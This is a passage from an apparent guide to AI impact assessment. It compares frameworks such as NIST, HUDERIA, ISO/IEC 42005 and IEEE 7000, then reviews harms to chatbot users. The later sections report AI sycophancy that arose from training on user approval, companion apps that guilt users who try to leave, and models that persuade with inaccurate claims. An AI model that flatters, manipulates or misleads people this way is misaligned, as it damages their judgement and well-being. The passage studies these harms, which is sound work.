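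In the housing case, mapping the risks would mean listing the tenants and the ways they report repairs. Measuring them would mean comparing waiting times between language groups, and managing them would mean changing or dropping the ranking. Governing would mean deciding who is accountable for this work. The same four functions cover technical and societal risks, so a team that checks accuracy also has to check how long each group of tenants waits. The *measure* function is the most likely to miss societal harm, because a tenant's loss of trust in the landlord is harder to count than waiting times. NIST wants users to document the risks they cannot measure, but documenting a risk puts little pressure on anyone to act.

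The American government has since tried to narrow the framework. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The passages most at risk of removal are a heading on diversity in the teams that manage AI risk and an item on the environmental impact of training models. The twelve risks in NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI also include environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content.

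NIST's later publications have been mostly technical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay praises the 2023 framework for considering the whole setting in which people use AI, but finds that NIST and its AI centre have since concentrated on matters such as evaluating the misuse of powerful models. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft on applying its cybersecurity framework to AI. Irigoyen and colleagues were still describing version 1.0 of the AI framework in July 2026. Companies that use any version of the AI framework can keep misinformation and environmental load on their own lists of harms, and Japan's classification already has headings for both.

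### Questioning the use of AI before assessing it

HUDERIA puts more weight than Article 27 on the decision to use AI in the first place. It offers guidance on judging how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first part of a practical companion, the HUDERIA Model, on 25 February 2026. Public bodies and companies can both use it, and neither has to. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements:

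1. *Context-based risk analysis*, or COBRA. A team with mixed expertise describes the system, its purpose and the people it may affect. The team then looks for risk factors, maps possible impacts, and sorts systems by how much further work they need.
2. *Stakeholder engagement*. The team uses the knowledge of people whom the system may affect to check its account of the harms and the planned remedies.
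3. *Risk and impact assessment*. The team examines each impact in more detail and judges its severity and probability.
4. *Mitigation plan*. The team decides on measures, gives people access to remedies where appropriate, and sets a schedule for review.

The part of the Model approved in 2026 supports COBRA with lists of risk factors in a system's field of application, design and deployment, and lists of sensitive sectors and areas of concern. The Council describes risk factors as conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. One example is a history of discrimination in the field.

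COBRA includes an early check on whether AI is an appropriate solution to the problem. This check might have led the housing association to realise that it wanted to know which homes had no heating, and that it could learn this better from a short form than from a ranking of messages. HUDERIA also assesses risks to democracy and the rule of law in their own right. Idaho's appeals would raise a rule-of-law concern even if every allowance had been correct, because people could not appeal to an official with the power to overturn a wrong one.

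The Council lets users change the order of the elements or apply only some of them. This makes HUDERIA easy to combine with other frameworks, including NIST's and the EU's, but it also means that an outsider learns little from hearing that an organisation used it. The sorting step is meant to keep the work proportionate for systems with little or no risk, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page, but it can also end an assessment too early. A repair queue looks like harmless office software, so the association might have stopped at this step, before speaking to any tenants. Talking to a few affected people before the sorting would take little effort and help guard against this.

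HUDERIA and Article 27 both start from rights, but some ethical concerns do not fit easily under a legal right. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers applying for EU funding, therefore combines a FRIA with an ethics assessment. The note is expert advice, not official EU guidance.

### What AI companies assess

Some AI companies have published their own methods, which vary in how much they cover harm from ordinary use. In *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025), Anthropic sorts possible harms into physical, psychological, economic and societal harms and effects on individual autonomy. It considers, among other things, how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and how much the technology contributes to it. The approach is separate from the company's policy on catastrophic risks,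 but many of its examples still concern misuse, such as fraud by someone who lets the model operate banking software. It also includes no form or thresholds, so an outsider could not use it to repeat an assessment.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, public since 2022, is more practical. For each intended use, a product team lists the stakeholders and the benefits and harms each may experience. A separate part of the form covers the effects of failure and misuse. The team must also flag "sensitive uses", which include those that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause injury, or threaten human rights. ISO/IEC 42005 has a similar division and some of the same vocabulary, so a team that knows one should find the other easy to follow.

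OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish frameworks for the most dangerous capabilities of their models, and these have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of risk. The April 2025 revision removed the category, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, as a capability that could let someone systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models, so OpenAI still has to study it for the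 EU.

The difference matters less for everyday harm, because both frameworks deal with severe harm on a large scale. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely person slightly more dependent each week would be unlikely to reach either threshold. Someone deploying a product built on these models can use the companies' test results as evidence about the model, but they don't measure how the product affects its customers.

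### Why testing a model is not enough

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay extends this point to AI governance as a whole. It argues that even good model evaluations cannot prevent harm from AI in use on their own, because harm comes from the interaction of technology, organisations and people. After Hurricane Katrina, the government spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans. But the broken levee was only one reason nearly 1,400 people died, and other causes, such as weakened public services, needed different solutions. Similarly, a developer can block certain outputs from a chatbot and still miss the user whose very long conversation makes the model's safety training less effective.

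The essay recommends working backwards from the harm that people might suffer. An assessor should trace which parts of the system produce it together, then intervene wherever that would do the most good, whether by changing the model, retraining staff or changing an office procedure. Safety engineers who use STPA begin with losses for much the same reason. The essay also recommends involving outside experts and affected people, since a company's routines can filter out information it needs.

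Supporters of testing at the level of the model reasonably reply that some outputs are harmful wherever they appear, and that a developer can block them once, while thousands of deployers would each have to deal with them separately. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, and the essay itself cites research suggesting that developers can train a model not to produce some of them. Developers also have expertise that small deployers lack. Which side is right depends on where the harm arises. For example, no test of the housing association's ranking model would have shown who was waiting for a boiler.

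Under the essay's proposal, deployers would assess only their own uses of AI and leave systemic risks to others. That is realistic for a single landlord, but governments and regulators would then have to study the harms that build up across many deployers.

### Cost, vagueness and paperwork

Businesses object that assessments cost too much, and EU legislators have partly agreed. In the Omnibus they write that complying with the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected. They give no figure and blame late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. EDRi replies that guidance and properly funded authorities would have solved those problems without a delay. The legislators' explanation supports that reply, at least for the FRIA, which nobody had yet been required to carry out when they postponed it. Free tools should also reduce the cost. In October 2026 the Catalan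 data protection authority released a desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Article 27 requires a deployer to list "specific risks of harm" but does not specify how serious a risk must be before the deployer should act. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, and HUDERIA sets goals but lets users decide how to meet them. Two careful teams could therefore apply the same framework to the same system and disagree. Irigoyen and colleagues add that many published methods remain theoretical or belong to a single field, and that few have been tested thoroughly across different organisations. The flexibility is useful because no single threshold would suit both a repair queue and a police database, but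 an assessor should state which threshold they chose and why, so that others can challenge it.

A public hospital in the EU that buys a high-risk system may need a DPIA and a FRIA, and it may also want ISO certification. All of these call for a description of the system, its purpose and its data, which the hospital can write once to avoid duplicating work. ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on aligning an impact assessment with other assessments. The parts on who may be harmed, and how, need separate thought for each assessment, because a DPIA, a FRIA and an ISO assessment differ most there.

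### Choosing a framework

An organisation with a legal duty should start with the assessment the law requires and use a voluntary framework to cover what it leaves out. A public agency in the EU could complete the Article 27 template and add HUDERIA's early check on whether AI is suitable. The housing association, which probably has no duty to do a FRIA, could use the same check and then record its findings under the headings of ISO/IEC 42005. A company that already manages risk with NIST's framework would gain more from making sure its *map* stage includes people who never use the product than from switching frameworks.

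| Framework | Who must use it | Whose harm counts | When | How it joins technical and societal risks | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 FRIA | Certain deployers in the EU, from 2 December 2027 | People and groups affected by the deployer's use | Before first use, with updates | The deployer adds its knowledge of the setting to the provider's information | The law requires it |
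| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, though 42001 certification requires an impact assessment | Individuals, groups and societies | At points the organisation sets during the system's life | Separate clauses for benefits and harms, and for failures and misuse | You need a thorough record or plan to seek certification |
| NIST framework | Nobody | People, organisations and ecosystems | Throughout the system's life | Both kinds pass through the same four functions | You want one process for all AI risks |
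| HUDERIA | Nobody | People and groups, plus democracy and the rule of law | From the first plans, with repeated review | Risk factors from application, design and deployment feed one assessment | You have not yet decided whether to use AI |
| Microsoft's template | Microsoft's own product teams | Stakeholders in each intended use | During development | Benefits and harms in one part, failure and misuse in another | You build products and want a ready-made form |
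| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frontier frameworks | The companies themselves | People at risk of severe, large-scale harm | Around the development and release of a model | They mainly test what the model can do | You need evidence about a model to use in your own assessment |

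## How to list the values and people at stake

Whichever framework an organisation picks, its staff have to work out who could lose what. They can start from a charter of legal rights, a published list of principles, or what affected people tell them.

### Three places to start

Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Sustainability in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants, that human rights bind governments and officials, and that people can seek a legal remedy for a breach. An assessor who records a harm as discrimination can therefore tell managers which law they risk breaking.

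But legal rights don't cover everything people care about. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) compares how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when a user said "I am so sad". An American Alexa device said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex said that nobody had said life was fun. Children who grow up with one of these assistants might learn comfort from the first or toughness from the second, but neither answer infringes anyone's rights.

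A published list of values is quick to use, and more than 80 institutions have issued one. The most common entries are transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and privacy. According to Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, a list gives designers a starting point and makes it more acceptable to discuss values in firms that rarely do. But a list is always incomplete, and it can lead designers to overlook the values it omits. Its entries can also be too abstract to apply. Leslie and Rincón's workbook derives four values from known hazards of AI, and one of them, to connect with each other "sincerely, openly, and inclusively", would not help anyone decide how a repair queue should treat a two-word message.

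Spiekermann and Winkler describe students in Vienna who studied a location-tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group read no list but visited the shop and talked to customers. This second group concluded that the most important value was helpfulness, meaning that staff would come when a customer needed them, and that customers cared less about privacy if they got this help in return. Since only the second group visited the shop, we can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the visit.

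Values gathered this way fit the case, but they depend on who takes part. Sales assistants, whom customers could summon through the app, might have named different ones. It therefore makes sense to talk to several groups first, then use the charter and the list to look for values they missed.

### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and others at the University of Washington have developed *value sensitive design* since the mid-1990s as a way to account for human values while designing technology. They divide the people and organisations a system affects into *direct stakeholders*, who use the system or its output, and *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected without using it. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning observe that designers of computerised medical records often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little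 thought to patients' privacy.

Almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and her co-authors give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They also want designers to justify leaving a group out. For each remaining group, the designers list benefits and harms, then name the value behind each one.

Three kinds of study follow. A conceptual study works out what a value means in the case at hand, an empirical study looks at how people experience it, and a technical study examines which features of the system support or hinder it. Friedman and colleagues used all three in their early work on cookies, the small files that websites store through a browser. They first broke informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked two leading browsers against these criteria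 and found that in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. So they redesigned a third browser, Mozilla, to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. While trying out the design, they realised that people who get too many consent requests stop paying attention, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. The empirical work had changed their original definition, which is why they recommend alternating between the three kinds of study.

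### From a value to a requirement: IEEE 7000

Value sensitive design leaves teams a lot of freedom. Organisations that want a fixed procedure can use IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the international edition. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists the standard's four main processes: describing how and where the system will operate, eliciting and ranking values, turning those values into requirements, and designing the system to reduce risks to them.

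To elicit values, the project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: which human, social or economic values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of those it affects in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which principles that it touches does the team consider so important that society should keep them?

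The second question suits the voice assistants well. If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question.

In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who examined a telemedicine start-up found 54 values it might violate and 63 it might promote. The team groups the values around *core values*, which people want for their own sake. Under each core value, it lists *value qualities*, the particular ways the system could serve or undermine that value. It then consults law and philosophy for qualities that nobody mentioned.

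Next, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups using seven criteria. These include whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can accept responsibility for the order they choose. They also consider laws and ethical guidelines, so privacy would move back up the fashion shop's list. The ranking sets priorities for development, but weighing one value against another is a separate task.

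The team then writes an *ethical value requirement* for each quality, with a testable threshold where possible. It identifies what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control for each threat. The team records the whole chain in a *Value Register*.

Suppose a café chain is replacing shift-scheduling software like the system at Starbucks, and its staff say they want control over their own time. The entries below are invented.

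| Step | Entry in the register |
|---|---|
| Core value | A worker's control over their own time |
| Value quality | Being able to refuse a late change without losing work |
| Requirement | The chain publishes shifts 14 days ahead and changes them only if the worker agrees. Over the next eight weeks, workers who refuse are offered at least 95% as many hours as similar colleagues who agree |
| Threats | The software learns who tends to refuse and offers them fewer shifts; managers press people by phone |
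| Controls | The software receives no data on refusals; the chain pays a reserve of staff to cover gaps |
| Test | Every quarter, an auditor checks the notice given and compares the hours offered to the two groups |

The chain now treats a harm that its old specification ignored as a fault that somebody must fix. One of the controls is a staffing decision, which no programmer could make alone. The test would still miss a worker who accepts every change out of fear, so the chain should also survey its staff anonymously.

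Spiekermann and Winkler report that this approach uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, and the case studies come largely from their own circle, so independent results would be more convincing. A longer list of harms also isn't necessarily better. The drawbacks they report are more credible because they count against the method. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. At a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose, managers were reluctant to make changes. An organisation that buys finished software can change even less, but it can elicit values before it chooses a product and write the requirements into the contract.

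### At risk before any harm occurs

IEEE 7000 defines ethical risk as a risk to ethical values, while a British standard for robots defines it as the probability of ethical harm. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) think a focus on harm leaves out wrongs that hurt nobody, such as driving recklessly down a street without hitting anyone. They define ethical risk for AI as the possibility that one stakeholder will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. A person is *at* ethical risk if they depend on someone who makes decisions about the system and might neglect their duties.

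To find such dependence, an assessor asks who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. Douglas and colleagues adapt four patterns from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

| Pattern | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A | B | B | An AI developer, and patients whose surgeon uses tools its system designed |
| Guarantor | A | B | A | Microsoft, which promises to pay some users' copyright costs |
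| Negative externality | A | A | B | The same developer, and the worker who 3D-prints the tools |
| Adjudicatory | A | B | C | A regulator that decides who may gain and who bears the risk |

Depending on someone becomes a wrong, called *domination*, when the other party's power is arbitrary, meaning that no effective and commonly known rules limit it. Passengers in a self-driving taxi depend on the company, but they chose the ride and the company answers to them. Pedestrians and other drivers also depend on the company, without having chosen to. Traffic law places some limits on the company, but beyond that they can do little except campaign for a ban.

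In the housing case, the association decides how to rank repairs and benefits from meeting its target, while tenants bear the risk of a long wait. A tenant who writes little English was therefore at ethical risk from the day the ranking began, even if their boiler was working. An assessor could not yet have seen this risk in the waiting times, but could have asked who was able to make the association change a tenant's place in the queue. If nobody could, that would have been reason enough to act. A right to have a member of staff reconsider the ranking within two days would have made tenants less dependent on the association.

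The account is more useful for identifying the people at stake than for deciding whom to prioritize, because nearly everyone depends on somebody's decisions. It also relies heavily on decision-makers' responsibilities. Douglas and colleagues say these keep dependence from turning into domination, but under the definition they borrow, only effective rules can do that. The association's duty to tenants does little for them if they cannot enforce it.

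### When people disagree

Designers may build their own values into a system without noticing. The makers of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, favoured protecting the environment, while some of the people affected wanted room for business or strong property rights. The team listed its own values separately from those the project would openly support (fairness, accountability and democracy) and held regular reviews to keep the two apart. Each group could then judge a plan by the measures it cared about, such as the amount of rural land lost. This works for a tool that informs a debate, but not for a repair queue, which must put some people ahead of others.

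Another method, *value dams and flows*, helps a team choose between designs. The team first drops any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favours those that many people like. Researchers used it with heart patients, who viewed mock-ups of ways to secure an implanted device, including a tattoo of its password. Studies have set the threshold for objections at around 7–10%, and Friedman and colleagues say the right figure is an open question. If tenants who write little English make up 5% of stakeholders, an option could still pass even if all of them strongly objected. It would be safer to apply the threshold within each group.

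Changing the rules around a system sometimes eases a conflict. One large software company wanted its employees to share knowledge, but the employees worried about their reputations. The company combined anonymous posting with a policy on how contributions would count in performance reviews.

Junior workers need a way to object without risking their jobs, and children may need an advocate. Assessors should consider how their own backgrounds differ from those of the people affected. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, includes this step in its stakeholder engagement process.

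Values also shift as people live with a technology. Friedman and her co-authors think some values are universal in the abstract but vary in form. Inuit families in igloos, for example, keep some privacy through conventions rather than separate rooms. An assessor can therefore expect privacy to still matter even as people's views of a particular kind of tracking change. The older shoppers accepted tracking in return for help, so their agreement no longer means much if the shop later cuts its staff and keeps the tracking. Technology can also change the people who judge it. Douglas and colleagues mention *moral deskilling*, in which people who hand moral decisions to AI get worse at making them, so contentment among long-standing users is weaker evidence than it looks. If a value emerges after release, a team can add it to the Value Register and repeat the analysis.

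### Whether participation changes anything

Involving people who do the work can uncover risks that developers miss, according to research cited in *Co-Producing AI* (2025). For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The guidance recommends participation partly to give affected communities more power, but the practitioners involved people mainly to please customers and comply with rules.

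Most of the survey's respondents came from a paid online panel that could not filter for AI practitioners directly, so its results are only a rough guide, but earlier studies cited by Kallina and colleagues support them. In a review of 80 academic papers on software projects, most teams had involved outsiders without letting them influence the core objectives. In another study, even practitioners who favoured public participation said in interviews that they rarely saw it at work.

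Critics call the worst forms of consultation "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) summarises their charge that designers benefit at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they made undemocratically. Timing contributes to this, since experts often consult people in only one phase and keep control of how to define the problem and whether to deploy the system.

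Defenders reply that this is an argument for giving participants more power. *The Right to AI* (2025) attributes tokenism to inviting people to participate without giving them decision-making power or following through. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which compares eight participatory projects, concludes that cities should involve residents when commissioning and buying systems, pay for that involvement, and give residents an enforceable right to it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records people's contributions and what influence they had.

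The reply is persuasive about what went wrong, but there is much less evidence that these remedies improve the resulting systems. They are at least easy to try on a small scale. The housing association could pay a few tenants, including some who write little English, to review the draft contract while the surveyor's ranking is still a proposed target. It could then publish what they asked for, what it changed, and why it refused the rest.

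## Harms to people who use AI products

People who talk to a chatbot every evening chose to use it, unlike the tenants in the housing case, who did not choose the system that ranked their messages. Many of these users like the chatbot, but that is weak evidence that it does them good. Developers train models partly on what users approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement, so models can learn to agree with users too readily. Companies that benefit when people stay longer also have a reason to make leaving harder. And when people use a tool to do a task for them, they lose the practice that kept them good at it.

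### Training on approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they don't deserve it.

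After a model's basic training, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts, scores each answer with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

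OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. It has since called that the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

Whether the update worked as specified depends on what counts as the specification. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, so by that standard the update was a technical failure. But it passed the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it. An assessor who reads a company's principles should therefore ask which of them the company tests for.

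### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models, on average, told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

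The team then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI reply that either backed or blamed them. In the second, 800 others discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a disagreeable version of GPT-4o. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the disagreeable one. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was about half a point (10%) lower. They also rated the quality of the model's answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

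These numbers probably overstate the effect of flattery. The researchers instructed the disagreeable version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so they were comparing praise with condemnation. The effect of a friend who simply listened would fall somewhere in between. The researchers also recorded people's intentions just after the conversation and did not check whether anyone apologised.

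Two of the same researchers helped run a follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It made a fairer comparison, between a sycophantic model and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an added experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the harshness of the disagreeable model, though it isn't a failed replication because the team measured different outcomes.

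In their main three-week experiment, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an assigned model every other day or used none. At the end, people with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral model. The sycophantic group spent just as much time with others, but had become nearly as willing to take a problem to the AI as to close friends and family. The team attributes the lower satisfaction to effortless understanding, which they think raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The 0.19-point difference is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it grows or fades.

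Flattery also affects opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which agreeable models made people more extreme and certain in their attitudes, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

### Companions and loneliness

Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked paid online participants to spend 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It rose among those who did nothing, and YouTube made no clear difference. The team excluded about half of its 601 recruits for failing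 a comprehension check, but including them did not change the pattern. In another experiment by the team, a chatbot relieved loneliness consistently over a week.

A longer trial with a different comparison was less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The chatbot did no better than the journal. Both results can be true, since someone may feel better after each chat without being less lonely two weeks later.

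The trial most often cited as evidence of harm is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

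But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more because of it, so the result does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers concede that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

The engaging voice held people's attention longer. Those randomly assigned to it spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. With time held constant, the engaging-voice group was less dependent on the chatbot than the text group, but this advantage faded with heavier use. An assessor therefore has reason to check for dependence when a design keeps people talking longer, but can't infer it from the extra minutes alone.

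### Wanting it more and liking it less

A larger British trial varied the chatbot's warmth itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in measured amounts. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

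At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more than they had at first. But people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

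Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. Both had risen for 45% of participants, as they might in an ordinary friendship. Sadness had risen while liking fell for 23%, which the team treats as an early sign of dependence. The warm versions of the chatbot produced one extra such case for every 23 people who used them instead of a cold version. When people also used the warm versions to discuss emotional matters, as users of companion apps do, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

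This trial is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's warmth can create dependence, because it randomly assigned participants to versions that differed in warmth. However, sadness at the end of a chat is much less serious than addiction, and the researchers made no clinical diagnoses. They also compared people who used a chatbot for a month with people who had a single conversation, but did not assign participants to those two groups at random. The trial is therefore weaker evidence on whether to use a chatbot at all than on how warm to make it.

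Llama 3.1 is far less capable than the models of late 2026, but there is reason to expect the effect to carry over. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour towards users increased steadily. Attachment was strongest at half the maximum setting. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on the same scale, so making models somewhat warmer would move them towards the setting with the strongest effect.

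Evidence over a full year is thinner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The link was weak. Through reduced time with others, an increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether people saw friends less because they used chatbots or used chatbots because they already saw friends less. The 743 people who did not answer again may have fared better or worse than those who did.

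Some companies try to keep users by pressuring them not to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five responded with tactics such as making them feel guilty, hinting at what they would miss, or role-playing an attempt to physically restrain them. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. The review also cites a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people, in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. Companion apps are therefore not inherently addictive, and an assessor should look at what a particular app does when someone tries to leave.

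### The Character.AI case

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including ones that play friends, romantic partners and therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to hold children's attention, and that her son had become dependent on one of them. Other families brought similar cases.

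In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the judge did not find that a chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, told the court they had agreed to settle with her, so no jury would decide whether a chatbot caused the death.

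The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes press reports of suicide and psychosis among chatbot users, but finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable, but these people may also use chatbots more. OpenAI's counts of users in distress cannot distinguish between these explanations.

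An assessor asks whether a product's design exposes children to a serious risk that the company could reduce. The assessor can answer that before a court decides whether the product caused a particular death, and without a controlled trial, which no ethics committee would approve to test whether a product causes deaths. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, a restriction it could have considered before it admitted them.

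Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy exposed users to a harm that few would have thought about when they signed up, because their conversations could now be sold. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the sale still needs the court's approval. Character.AI says the buyer will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

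Those conversations are likely to be intimate. In the British trial, people's comfort with telling the chatbot personal things averaged 68 out of 100, well above any other sign of attachment, and the warm versions raised it further. A design that encourages people to confide therefore increases the harm they could suffer if their conversations are sold or leaked.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A model that changes someone's mind can harm them only if it uses bad evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that developers can make models persuade people with bad evidence without intending to. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They told each model which side to argue and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a group that had no such conversation.

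Conversations with AI models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

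As the models produced more claims, a smaller share of them held up. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, against fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The team used another AI model to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Changes in training often had a similar effect:

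| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
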